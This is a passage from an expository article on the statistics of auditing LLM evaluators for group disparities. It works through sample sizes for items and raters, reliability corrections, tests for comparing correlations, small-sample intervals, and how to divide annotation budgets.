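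When an estimate of reliability is too low, the correction overshoots. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found this when correcting results from short questionnaires. Sometimes no correction is possible, for instance when the two halves of a sample don't correlate positively. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) drops a survey scenario from its corrected average when this happens with the LLM's own repeated answers. In an audit, the groups dropped for this reason would mostly be the smallest.

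The correction also assumes that the evaluator doesn't share the raters' mistakes. Resnick and colleagues describe an evaluator that agrees with 90% of human labels when 90% of those labels are correct. That evaluator could be right every time, or it could copy all the human errors, add others of its own, and be right only 80% of the time.

A corrected figure is not comparable with an uncorrected one. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports a corrected correlation of 0.83 for its automated scorer of spoken language. According to the paper, that number should not be treated as the human standard, because a single trained rater's correlation with the consensus of 80 raters was 0.62.

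The auditor can also avoid group averages by scoring the evaluator against one rater at a time and then averaging the scores, as Resnick and colleagues advise. The expected result is the same for a group of four as for a group of 30. When Alipour and colleagues analyzed individual ratings, the LLMs' chance of giving exactly the same label as a rater was only about 2 percentage points lower for Black raters than for White raters (own calculation from their regression, before they added other explanations). This figure pools all five datasets and is on a different scale from the correlations, so it doesn't show how much of the POPQUORN gap was false, but it does suggest a much smaller difference than 0.67 against 0.42.

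Individual ratings can also be compared with a human benchmark. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) sets one rater aside and checks whether the LLM or that rater better matches the remaining raters. Both are compared with the same noisy target, so the effect of group size largely cancels out. Base rates can still affect the result. In an example where 89% of the labels are 5, an LLM that always answers 5 would pass the test, and the paper suggests giving rare labels more weight.

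### When a group disagrees more within itself

The remedies give conflicting answers when one group is more divided than another. Suppose that an evaluator's true correlation is 0.65 with three groups. Two of them differ only in size, and the other is large but has a lower single-rater reliability, 0.15 instead of 0.25 (own calculations):

| Measure | 30 raters, reliability 0.25 | 4 raters, reliability 0.25 | 30 raters, reliability 0.15 |
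|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the group's average | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| The same, with 4 raters drawn from each group | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Average correlation with individual raters | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Correlation corrected for reliability | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Evaluator's correlation with the other raters, divided by a member's | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Every remedy removes the false gap between the large group and the small one, but the remedies give different results for the divided group. Drawing equal samples widens the gap from 0.02 to 0.07. The evaluator appears to serve the divided group worse when the auditor uses individual raters, and equally well after the correction. It appears to serve the group better when the auditor compares it with the group's own members, because those members predict one another's opinions poorly.

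Which answer is right depends on why the members disagree. If they are careless or misread the instructions, their disagreement is noise and the auditor should correct for it. If they sincerely hold different views, Resnick and colleagues argue that an evaluator's usefulness is its average agreement with individuals, and the lower figure of 0.25 then reflects a real difference, since members of the divided group will more often get a label they reject. This isn't evidence that the evaluator favours other groups, because no evaluator that gives each item a single score could average more than 0.39 with the divided group's members, compared with 0.50 with members of other groups. Asking raters to judge some items twice would help separate the two explanations, since a careless rater will often contradict herself.

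The same arithmetic affects the main finding of Alipour and colleagues. They report that text difficulty, agreement within a group and raters' sensitivity to offence explain far more of the LLMs' agreement with people than race and gender do. But they define a difficult text as one on which raters' labels vary. Any evaluator that gives one label per text will match fewer raters on such texts, whatever its biases, so part of this result would appear with any LLM.

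None of these remedies makes a small group more informative. Correcting the four-rater correlation from 0.49 to 0.65 also raises its standard error by about a third, which increases the minimum detectable gap.

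## How many items are needed

In the hypothetical audit, where the evaluator agrees with 80% of one group's judgments and 75% of the other's, the auditor needs about 1,090 independent items per group for 80% power. She needs far fewer if both groups judge the same items, but several times more in total if one group supplies only a small share of them.

### The formula for two groups

The minimum detectable gap is 2.8 standard errors, so the auditor can set 2.8 standard errors equal to the gap she wants to detect and solve for the number of items. With $n$ items in each group, the formula of Singh and colleagues becomes

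$$n=\frac{(z_{\text{significance}}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{(\Delta-\Delta_0)^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap, $\Delta_0$ is the largest gap she is willing to tolerate, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the result on a single item. If she measures agreement (or accuracy, when she treats the human labels as correct), each item is either a match or a mismatch, and $\sigma^2=p(1-p)$. For rates of 80% and 75% and no tolerated gap,

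$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.16+0.1875)}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}090.$$

Because the formula squares the gap, halving it roughly quadruples the number of items (own calculations, for 80% power and a 5% significance level):

| Agreement with the two groups | Gap | Items per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 0.10 | 290 |
| 80% and 75% | 0.05 | 1,090 |
| 80% and 77.5% | 0.025 | 4,200 |
| 80% and 79% | 0.01 | 25,600 |

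The auditor has to guess the agreement rates before she has any data. Singh and colleagues suggest taking them from earlier audits or a small pilot study. If she has neither, she can assume rates near 50%, where the variance is largest, and plan for about 1,570 items per group to detect any gap of 0.05 (own calculation).

Tolerating a small gap is often reasonable, because the human process that the evaluator replaces may also have had a gap. Singh and colleagues propose using that gap as the tolerance. But allowing a tolerance increases the number of items needed. If the auditor tolerates a gap of 0.02 and the true gap is 0.05, she has to detect the remaining 0.03, which takes about 3,030 items per group (own calculation).

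The formula is also slightly stricter than the test it accompanies. Singh and colleagues test only whether the gap favours the group they expect to be privileged, but use the two-sided threshold of 1.96, so the chance of a false finding is 2.5% rather than 5%. An auditor who wants a one-sided 5% test can use 1.645, which reduces the number of items needed per group by about a fifth, from 1,090 to 860 (own calculation).

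### When one group is small

If group 1 supplies a share $p_1$ of the items, the total is

$$n_{\text{total}}=\frac{(z_{\text{significance}}+z_{\text{power}})^2}{(\Delta-\Delta_0)^2}\left(\frac{\sigma_1^2}{p_1}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{1-p_1}\right).$$

If an auditor samples posts without balancing the groups, and 5% are by writers from a minority group, she needs 5.3 times as many posts as with an even split for the same power, assuming equal variances. If the evaluator agrees with human labels on 75% of the minority's posts and 80% of the rest, she needs about 12,300 posts to detect this difference, compared with about 2,180 with an even split (own calculations).

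Only about 615 of those 12,300 posts come from the minority group, and they account for nearly all the sampling error. Even with unlimited posts from everyone else, she would need about 590 from the minority (own calculation). Many audits have far fewer. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' health risks, compared 78 groups. The median group had 308 people, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. At an agreement rate of 75%, the smallest gap an audit could detect is about 0.07 for a group of 308 and about 0.22 for a group of 30, even with an unlimited comparison group (own calculations).

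An auditor who can choose how many items to take from each group should sample in proportion to the groups' standard deviations:

$$p_1=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}.$$

Statisticians call this the Neyman allocation. For agreement rates of 80% and 75%, it splits the items 48 to 52, which saves about four items out of 2,180 compared with an even split (own calculation). Equal numbers are therefore nearly always good enough for overall agreement.

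### False positives and false negatives

Every item counts towards overall agreement. But a false-negative rate is the share of offensive comments that the evaluator missed, so only comments that people called offensive count towards it. Similarly, only comments that people called acceptable count towards the false-positive rate. If people call a share $b$ of a group's comments offensive, the variances to put into the formula are

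$$\sigma^2_{\text{FNR}}=\frac{\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR})}{b},\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{FPR}}=\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-b}.$$

Telling a false-negative rate of 20% from one of 25% takes 1,090 offensive comments per group. If a tenth of comments are offensive, the auditor has to collect about 10,900 comments per group to find that many. Detecting the same gap between false-positive rates requires collecting only about 1,210 comments per group, because nine-tenths of them are not offensive (own calculations).

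False-positive rates are often much lower than 20%, and low rates vary less from sample to sample. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate would take about 480 comments per group, fewer than for overall agreement. But when the rates are low, smaller gaps matter. If an evaluator wrongly flags 2% of one group's acceptable comments and 4% of another's, the second group's acceptable comments are wrongly removed twice as often. Detecting that gap takes about 1,260 comments per group (own calculations).

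Singh and colleagues show how much the required sample size depends on the choice of measure, using a model that predicts whether Americans have a high income. The share of people whom the model predicted to have high incomes differed by 0.09 between White and Black people, and detecting that gap would take 855 people in total. Detecting a larger gap of 0.11 in the true-positive rate would take 1,379 people. Detecting a gap of 0.003 in the share of "low income" predictions that were correct would take 846,671.

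Neyman allocation also becomes more useful here. If 20% of one group's posts break the rules and only 5% of another's do, and the evaluator misses a similar share of the violations in each group, the auditor should sample twice as many posts from the second group. This requires about 10% fewer posts in total than sampling the two groups equally (own calculation).

### When both groups judge the same items

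Evaluators find some comments harder than others. An evaluator may disagree with nearly all raters about a sarcastic comment, whatever their age. If younger and older raters judge separate samples, one group may happen to get more sarcastic comments, which creates a gap by chance. If both groups judge the same comments, the effect of that difficulty largely cancels out when the auditor subtracts one group's result from the other's.

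She therefore calculates the difference $D_i$ between the groups' agreement with the evaluator on each item, and bases the standard error on those differences:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{var}(D)}{N}},\qquad \text{var}(D)=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the groups' results on the same items. With rates of 80% and 75%, one rater from each group per item and a correlation of 0.5, about 550 shared items are enough. That is 1,100 judgments, compared with 2,180 for separate samples. With no correlation, the audit would still need only 1,090 items, because raters from both groups judge each item (own calculations).

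Miller gives a version of this for two language models that answer the same questions. It carries over to two groups, A and B, that judge the same items:

$$N=\frac{(z_{\text{significance}}+z_{\text{power}})^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of ratings per item from each group, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ now measure only how much results vary between ratings of the same item. The variance of the true gap across items is $\omega^2$. It is large if, for example, the evaluator agrees more with younger raters on jokes and more with older raters on swearing.

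More ratings per item shrink every term except $\omega^2$. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 items, raising $K$ from 1 to 10 ratings per item lowers the minimum detectable gap from 0.132 to 0.075. No number of ratings could lower it below 0.066 (own calculation), so detecting a smaller gap requires more items. The formula assumes that ratings are independent, which is untrue when the same few raters judge every item.

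### Items that come in clusters

Several replies from one conversation, or several essays by one student, are not independent items. If the evaluator misjudges a student's style in one essay, it will probably do so in the next. The usual standard error ignores this, so it is too small. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

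$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c T_c^2},$$

where $T_c$ is the total, over the items in cluster $c$, of each result minus the overall average. When both groups judge the same items, the auditor puts the differences $D_i$ in place of the results.

The correction can be large. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller's clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. For MGSM, which has 2,500 questions made by translating 250 maths problems into several languages, the ratio was 1.9, and the questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones (own calculations from his figures).

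The auditor can multiply the required number of items by $1+(m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of items per cluster and $r$ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With ten essays per student and a correlation of only 0.1, she needs 1.9 times as many essays, about 2,070 per group instead of 1,090 (own calculation). She would not need the extra essays if she took one essay from each of 1,090 students per group.

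### Comparing two correlations

When the evaluator gives scores, the auditor may instead compare its correlation with one group's average ratings to its correlation with another's. These correlations are not independent, because the same evaluator scores go into both. Steiger's test allows for this. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, gives the formula:

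$$z=\frac{(Z_1-Z_2)\sqrt{N-3}}{\sqrt{2-2c}},\qquad Z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

$$c=\frac{r_{12}(1-2\bar{r}^2)-\tfrac{1}{2}\bar{r}^2(1-2\bar{r}^2-r_{12}^2)}{(1-\bar{r}^2)^2}.$$

$Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the two correlations, transformed so that their errors are closer to normally distributed. $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the two original correlations, and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two groups' average ratings. As $r_{12}$ increases, $c$ increases and the test can detect a smaller gap.

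Suppose an evaluator's scores on 350 conversations correlate at 0.60 with one group's average ratings and at 0.50 with another's, and the two groups' averages correlate at 0.80. Steiger's test gives $z=3.6$, well above the 1.96 threshold for significance. If the groups had judged separate sets of 350 conversations, $z$ would be 1.9, which is not significant. To detect this gap with 80% power, the auditor needs about 210 conversations if both groups judge the same ones, or about 760 per group if they judge separate sets (own calculations).

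Testing each correlation separately against zero does not show whether two correlations differ. In an example from García-Pérez with 120 observations, a correlation of 0.180 is significant and one of 0.179 is not, but that is no reason to conclude that the two differ. The free software *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) runs Steiger's test and nine others, and calculates a confidence interval for the difference.

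García-Pérez simulated ten tests of this kind and advises against five of them. None of the other five was reliable with every kind of non-normal data he tried. Group averages of safety ratings are often far from normal, with most items near one end of the scale. In that case, an auditor can resample the items with replacement many times, recalculate both correlations each time, and use the spread of the differences between them. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) uses resampling for a similar reason.

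The standard errors and tests so far account only for the error from sampling items. They indicate whether a gap would persist if the same people judged other items, but not whether it would persist with other people from the same groups. In the DICES data, two randomly chosen groups of 12 raters would typically differ by about 0.055 in their correlation with GPT-4. A gap of 0.10 between two groups of that size is only 1.8 times that typical difference, so the $z$ of 3.6 would greatly overstate the evidence that the groups differ (own calculation).

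### When there are few items

The formulas assume that estimates follow a normal curve, which is a poor approximation in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small language-model tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

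The problem is most obvious when an evaluator agrees with people on every item. If it matches 30 labels out of 30, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the auditor knew the true rate exactly. Wilson's interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 30 out of 30 it runs from 0.89 to 1 (own calculation).

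Newcombe's interval for the gap between rates in two separate samples combines the Wilson limits of the two rates. If the evaluator matches 30 of 30 labels in one group and 26 of 30 in another, the usual interval for the gap runs from 0.01 to 0.26, while Newcombe's runs from −0.01 to 0.30 and includes zero (own calculations). Because the usual interval excludes zero, an auditor using it would report a gap even though the evidence falls just short.

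Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval because it is easier to calculate and extends to more complicated designs. The auditor first treats every agreement rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $S$ matches in $N$ items, the rate has a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+N-S$. She draws thousands of values for each group, subtracts them in pairs and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. For the example above, this method gives a 97% probability that the evaluator agrees more with the first group (own calculation). When items came in clusters, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals of the right width at every sample size Bowyer and colleagues tried.

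If both groups judge the same few items, McNemar's test uses only the items on which the evaluator agreed with one group and not the other. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which uses the test to compare classifiers, replaces the normal approximation with the binomial distribution when there are fewer than 20 such items. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-p" version because the exact binomial test is too conservative. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split. If the evaluator agreed with only group A on 12 items and only group B on 4, the exact P value is 0.077 and the mid-p value is 0.049 (own calculation).

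Some samples are too small to produce a significant result, whatever method is used. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a group's results must be at each sample size to count as evidence of bias. For example, if an evaluator agrees with people 80% of the time overall, 13 items are too few to show at the 5% significance level that it agrees with one group more often, because even 13 matches out of 13 would occur by chance 5.5% of the time (own calculation).

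### Having people judge only some of the items

Human ratings cost far more than an evaluator's scores. An auditor might therefore run the evaluator on every item, have people judge a random subsample, and use the scores to fill in the rest. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, sets out such a two-stage design, with a "doubly robust" estimate of the average human rating:

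$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat{Y}_i+\frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-\hat{Y}_i)\right].$$

Here $\hat{Y}_i$ is the human rating that the auditor predicts from the LLM's score, $Y_i$ is the actual human rating, $\delta_i$ is 1 if a person judged the item and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of choosing that item for human review. The estimate starts from the predictions and corrects them using the errors found in the human-reviewed subsample. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the auditor chose the sampling probabilities.

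If an ordinary study would need $n^*$ human ratings, this design needs at least $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the predicted and real ratings. In Kim's example, with $n^*=200$ and $\rho^2=0.70$, 65 human ratings are enough when there are 2,000 LLM scores, and no number of LLM scores could bring that below 60. If the LLM predicts ratings better for some kinds of item, sending more of the other kinds to people saves at most another 13% in Kim's examples. If a small pilot overestimates $\rho^2$, the study will be too small.

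*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on such savings for measuring a model's accuracy with a few correct labels and many verdicts from an LLM judge. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5, so the verdicts can at best halve the number of correct labels needed. In the paper's experiments with models from 2024 and earlier, savings were usually below that limit, except when leading models judged much weaker ones. If the judge makes only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the model's errors, the maximum reduction in labels rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of $2/\varepsilon$.

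An evaluator's labels help less in estimating an agreement gap than in estimating Kim's average rating, because they are a poor guide to whether the evaluator matches people. Suppose an evaluator flags a third of comments as offensive and matches human raters on 70% of those and 85% of the others. Using its labels could reduce the number of human ratings needed to estimate how many comments people find offensive by 30%, but the number needed to estimate its agreement with people by only 3% (own calculation).

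Probabilities help more than labels, because an evaluator that is unsure of a comment is more likely to be wrong about it. Let $m$ be the chance that the evaluator's label for a comment differs from a rater's. If it always chooses the label that the group's raters are more likely to give, $m$ is at most 0.5. Let $e$ be the average of $m$, so that overall agreement is $1-e$. Without the probabilities, the variance per item is $e(1-e)$. With them, and with unlimited unrated items, it falls to the average of $m(1-m)$, which is at least $e/2$. The saving is therefore at most a factor of

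$$\frac{e(1-e)}{e/2}=2(1-e).$$

The factor-of-two limit also applies to agreement, where it is slightly tighter, at 1.6 when agreement is 80%. It applies as well to a gap between groups that judge separate items, because the variance of the gap is the sum of the two groups' variances. In the opening example, the number of human-rated items per group could fall from 1,090 to about 710 at best (own derivation).

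Extra information about the items can further improve precision. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, audited a model that detects depression from hospital records, with 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. They predicted the missing labels from the model's scores and from patients' age, sex, marital status and insurance. This cut the variance of the estimated racial gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates by at least 43.5%.

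How the auditor fills in the missing labels also matters. In one of Gao and Gronsbell's simulations, an older method that assumed a particular shape for the scores gave a precise but much too small estimate of the gap. Its 95% intervals contained the true gap about 70% of the time with 400 labels, and less than 40% with 1,000. Gao and Gronsbell avoid this bias by fitting the predictions separately in each group, in a way that makes the errors average out even if the model is wrong.

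A second, better model could also exceed the factor of two, but disagreement among raters limits how much better it can be. If an evaluator matches 80% of raters' judgments and the best possible labels would match 85%, then $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.75 and the limit is a factor of about 2.7 (own calculation).

The limit does not hold for a gap between groups that judge the same items. Suppose two groups give identical labels except on 5% of comments, where the evaluator always matches the first group's label. With a judge that could identify those comments, an auditor could measure the gap without any further human ratings, even if the judge could not predict the evaluator's other mistakes. Dorner and colleagues also note that cancellation can make a difference between two scores easier to estimate than the separate scores suggest. But to benefit, an auditor needs a model that can predict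 where the groups disagree.

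## How many raters are needed, and how to divide a budget between raters and items

An audit that compares groups of raters needs enough raters as well as enough items. In a plausible example with 11 raters per group and 350 items, about the size of the DICES audit, doubling the number of raters lowers the minimum detectable gap from 0.124 to 0.089, while doubling the number of items lowers it only to 0.122.

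### Why a claim about a group needs a sample of people

Suppose an auditor asks one person under 40 and one person over 40 to label the same 10,000 comments. The evaluator agrees with 80% of the younger person's labels and 70% of the older person's. With so many comments, the gap between these two people is almost certainly real. But two people of the same age could easily differ that much, so the auditor has learned almost nothing about the effect of age. If the same two people labeled another 10,000 comments, she could estimate the gap between them more precisely, but she would still have no data on anyone else.

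Some audits need only enough items, because their conclusions cover only the people who did the rating. For example, a company might ask whether an evaluator agrees more with its legal team or its safety team, and care about nobody outside those teams. But a claim about people over 40 covers millions of people who took no part in the audit, so its standard error has to include how much the result would change with different raters.

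Three LLMs narrowly failed the test for Latinx raters in the DICES data, and Omar and colleagues conclude that testing each group separately exposes a misalignment that pooled testing averages out. They may be right, but the data contain only 22 Latinx raters. Because the failures were narrow, a different sample of 22 could well have changed the verdict.

### The variance of the gap

Suppose two groups of $R$ raters each judge the same $N$ items. The auditor records whether the evaluator agreed with each judgment, averages the results within each group and subtracts. The variance of this gap (its squared standard error) is

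$$\text{var}(\text{gap})=\frac{2\sigma_r^2}{R}+\frac{2\sigma_{gi}^2}{N}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{RN}.$$

The factor of 2 appears because both groups contribute error. Statisticians call the three $\sigma^2$ quantities variance components.

The rater variance, $\sigma_r^2$, measures how much people in the same group differ in their overall agreement with the evaluator. Only adding raters reduces its effect.

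The group-by-item variance, $\sigma_{gi}^2$, measures how much the gap depends on the choice of items, and only adding items reduces its effect. It equals $\omega^2/2$, where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true gap across items in the earlier formula for shared items.

The residual variance, $\sigma_e^2$, captures variation specific to one person's judgment of one item, such as a memory that a comment brings back or a misclick. Every extra judgment helps average it out, so the formula divides it by $RN$. Item difficulty does not appear in the formula because it cancels when both groups judge the same items.

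For an example, take standard deviations of 0.10 for raters, 0.10 for group-by-item differences and 0.40 for the residual. A rater standard deviation of 0.10 means that if the evaluator agrees with 70% of a group's judgments on average, its agreement with about two-thirds of the members lies between 60% and 80%. With 11 raters per group and 350 items,

$$\text{var}(\text{gap})=\frac{2\times 0.01}{11}+\frac{2\times 0.01}{350}+\frac{2\times 0.16}{3{,}850}\approx 0.00182+0.00006+0.00008.$$

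The standard error is 0.044, and the minimum detectable gap is 2.8 times that, or 0.124. Differences between raters account for 93% of the variance, which is why extra items achieve so little (own calculations):

| Raters per group | Items | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 350 | 0.124 |
| 11 | 700 | 0.122 |
| 11 | unlimited | 0.119 |
| 22 | 175 | 0.093 |
| 22 | 350 | 0.089 |
| 44 | 350 | 0.065 |
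| 100 | 350 | 0.046 |

The design with 22 raters and 175 items uses the same number of judgments as the one with 11 raters and 350 items, but it can detect a much smaller gap.

If the auditor cared only about these 22 people, the rater variance would drop out of the formula and the minimum detectable gap would be 0.033. With the same data, the auditor can therefore detect a small gap between two panels but miss a gap almost four times as large between the populations they came from.

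Recruiting more raters from only one group has limited value. If the smaller group can supply just 11 raters, the minimum detectable gap cannot fall below 0.089, however many raters the other group supplies. The multiplier of 2.8 is also slightly too low for so few raters, because the auditor has to estimate the spread between raters from the same small sample. Using a *t* distribution instead of the normal curve raises the multiplier to about 2.95 and the minimum detectable gap for two groups of 11 from 0.124 to 0.130 (own calculations).

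### Raters needed with the spread seen in DICES

The standard deviations in that example are assumptions, but Movva and colleagues supply a real one: the spread of 0.107 in individual raters' correlations with GPT-4. To detect a gap of $\Delta$ between two groups' average correlations with 80% power, an auditor needs

$$R=\frac{2\times(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.107^2}{\Delta^2}$$

raters per group. That is about 18 for a gap of 0.10, 72 for 0.05 and 200 for 0.03 (own calculations).

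GPT-4's correlation with a typical single rater is only about 0.3, so a gap of 0.05 is a sixth of that correlation (own calculation).

Aroyo and colleagues planned for 120 raters split equally among 12 groups defined by age and race. Ten raters per group would give a minimum detectable gap of 0.13. If the racial groups are not also split by age, most have about 22 raters, and the minimum detectable gap falls to 0.09. Between the 57 women and 47 men who remained after quality checks, the minimum detectable gap is 0.06 (own calculations). The data can therefore support comparisons between broad groups when the gap is fairly large, but not comparisons between narrow groups.

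Part of the spread of 0.107 is item noise, because 350 conversations don't measure a person's correlation with GPT-4 exactly. That noise probably accounts for at most a fifth of the variance. If so, an auditor would need at least 57 raters per group to detect a gap of 0.05 even with unlimited conversations per person, compared with 72 raters at 350 conversations each. With far fewer than 350 conversations each, she would need more than 72 (own calculations).

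### The error of counting ratings as independent

Eleven people who each judge 350 conversations produce 3,850 ratings. One person's ratings form a cluster, so they add less information than the same number of ratings from new people would. An analyst who uses the formula for independent judgments will therefore get a standard error that is too small.

The within-rater correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between raters. If each person gives $m$ ratings, the correction for clusters gives the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative:

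$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{Rm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of only 0.05, close to what the example's standard deviations imply, the denominator is 18.45, so the 3,850 ratings carry as much information as about 209 independent ones. Even with unlimited ratings each, 11 people could not provide more information than 220 independent ratings (own calculations).

Ignoring the correlation makes the standard error too small by a factor of 4.3. An auditor who compared two such groups with the usual 5% test would then declare a gap about 65% of the time when none existed (own calculation). Besides overstating power, the mistake can therefore make ordinary differences between people look like bias against a group.

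The simplest way to avoid treating a rater's ratings as independent is to calculate one agreement score for each rater and then compare the two groups' scores. The analysis then has 22 data points, one per rater. Shuffling whole raters between groups, as the DICES audit did, also accounts for the dependence among each rater's ratings. Neither method accounts for how results would vary with a different choice of items, so an auditor with few items needs a model that includes both rater and item variation.

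### Spreading the judgments over more people

If people are the scarce information, an auditor can ask each of them to do less. Suppose she can afford 3,850 judgments per group on 350 items, and every item gets 11 ratings from each group. She can still choose how many people supply them (own calculations, with the same standard deviations):

| Raters per group | Judgments per rater | Minimum detectable gap |
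|---|---|---|
| 11 | 350 | 0.124 |
| 35 | 110 | 0.075 |
| 110 | 35 | 0.050 |
| 385 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 3,850 | 1 | 0.034 |

Only the raters change in the table. Most of the improvement comes from the first hundred or so raters, after which the residual and the choice of items become the main sources of error.

Recruiting people costs money too. The auditor has to find them, record their traits, explain the task and check their work. If recruiting one rater costs $c_r$ and one judgment costs $c_j$, and there are plenty of items, the best number of judgments per rater is

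$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_r}{c_j}\times\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_r^2}}.$$

With the example's standard deviations, the second fraction is 16. If recruiting a rater costs as much as 20 judgments, each rater should judge about 18 items. The budget for 11 raters judging 350 items each would cover 107 raters judging 18 each, which would lower the minimum detectable gap from 0.124 to 0.057. Having each rater judge 350 items would be the cheapest way to measure a gap only if recruiting a rater cost as much as about 7,700 judgments (own derivation and calculations).

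The DICES design also lets researchers study how members of a group agree with one another on each conversation, and having each member rate more items is justified when a group is hard to reach. But a crossed design with only a few raters is an expensive way to measure an agreement gap between two groups.

### What studies of annotation budgets found

Researchers have mostly studied budgets for comparing AI models rather than groups of people. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) surveyed human evaluations at a 2019 conference on language technology. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. More than a quarter did not report how many raters took part.

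Card and colleagues then simulated such experiments, giving raters and items their own variance components. With the larger variances typical of their data, three raters and 100 items were too few unless the models differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with small variances, detecting a difference of 0.05 on 100 items required ten or more raters. They warn that a simulation that treats all raters as identical may overestimate power.

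Later work examined how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items ($N$) and ratings per item ($K$). Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even datasets chosen for their multiple ratings had too few per item. Their simulator generates human ratings from a distribution fitted to real data. It draws model A's answers from the same distribution, so A is as good as a model can be, and draws model B's from a slightly distorted version. Since B is worse by construction, a good design should detect the difference.

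The best way to divide the budget depended on the measure. When Homan and colleagues compared the models' average distance from the human ratings, adding ratings per item helped more than adding items. With 1,000 items, the difference became significant only with at least 25 ratings per item. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer, adding items helped more. A small change in a model's error often doesn't change which model is closer on that item, so extra ratings add less.

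Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, repeated the exercise for ratings that fall into categories. They report that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for every dataset on at least one measure, usually with more than ten ratings per item. The details in *Forest vs Tree* again differ sharply between measures. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation adds up the differences between the shares of people and of model answers that chose each label. These are the smallest budgets that gave a P value below 0.05 when the researchers replaced 30% of model B's answer distribution with noise:

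| Dataset | Majority-vote accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive comments, 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
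| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise practitioners to collect more items to check a model against the majority, and more ratings per item to capture the range of opinion.

An auditor should not copy the numbers in the last column. A budget of 500 ratings with 80 per item covers about six conversations, which works in the simulation because the noise damages model B in much the same way on every item. In the example above, six items would give a minimum detectable gap of at least 0.16 between two groups, however many people judged them, because the measured gap would depend so much on which six the auditor chose (own calculation). The paper also acknowledges that its recommendations have not been validated with newly collected data, which would have cost more than the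 laboratory could afford.

### What changes when a study keeps track of raters

These simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person, which Homan and colleagues name as a limitation. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used the bootstrap to measure the effect of this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*.

Researchers resampled the DICES data in two ways. The first drew a set of raters and kept all of each person's ratings, so a lenient rater stayed lenient across every conversation. The second drew raters afresh for each conversation, so a rater's leniency did not carry over. With 5,000 ratings, the P value for majority-vote accuracy was 0.045 with the first method and 0.019 with the second. The best number of ratings per item for one distance measure rose from 40 to 100. Since 100 was the highest number tried, the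 true optimum may be higher.

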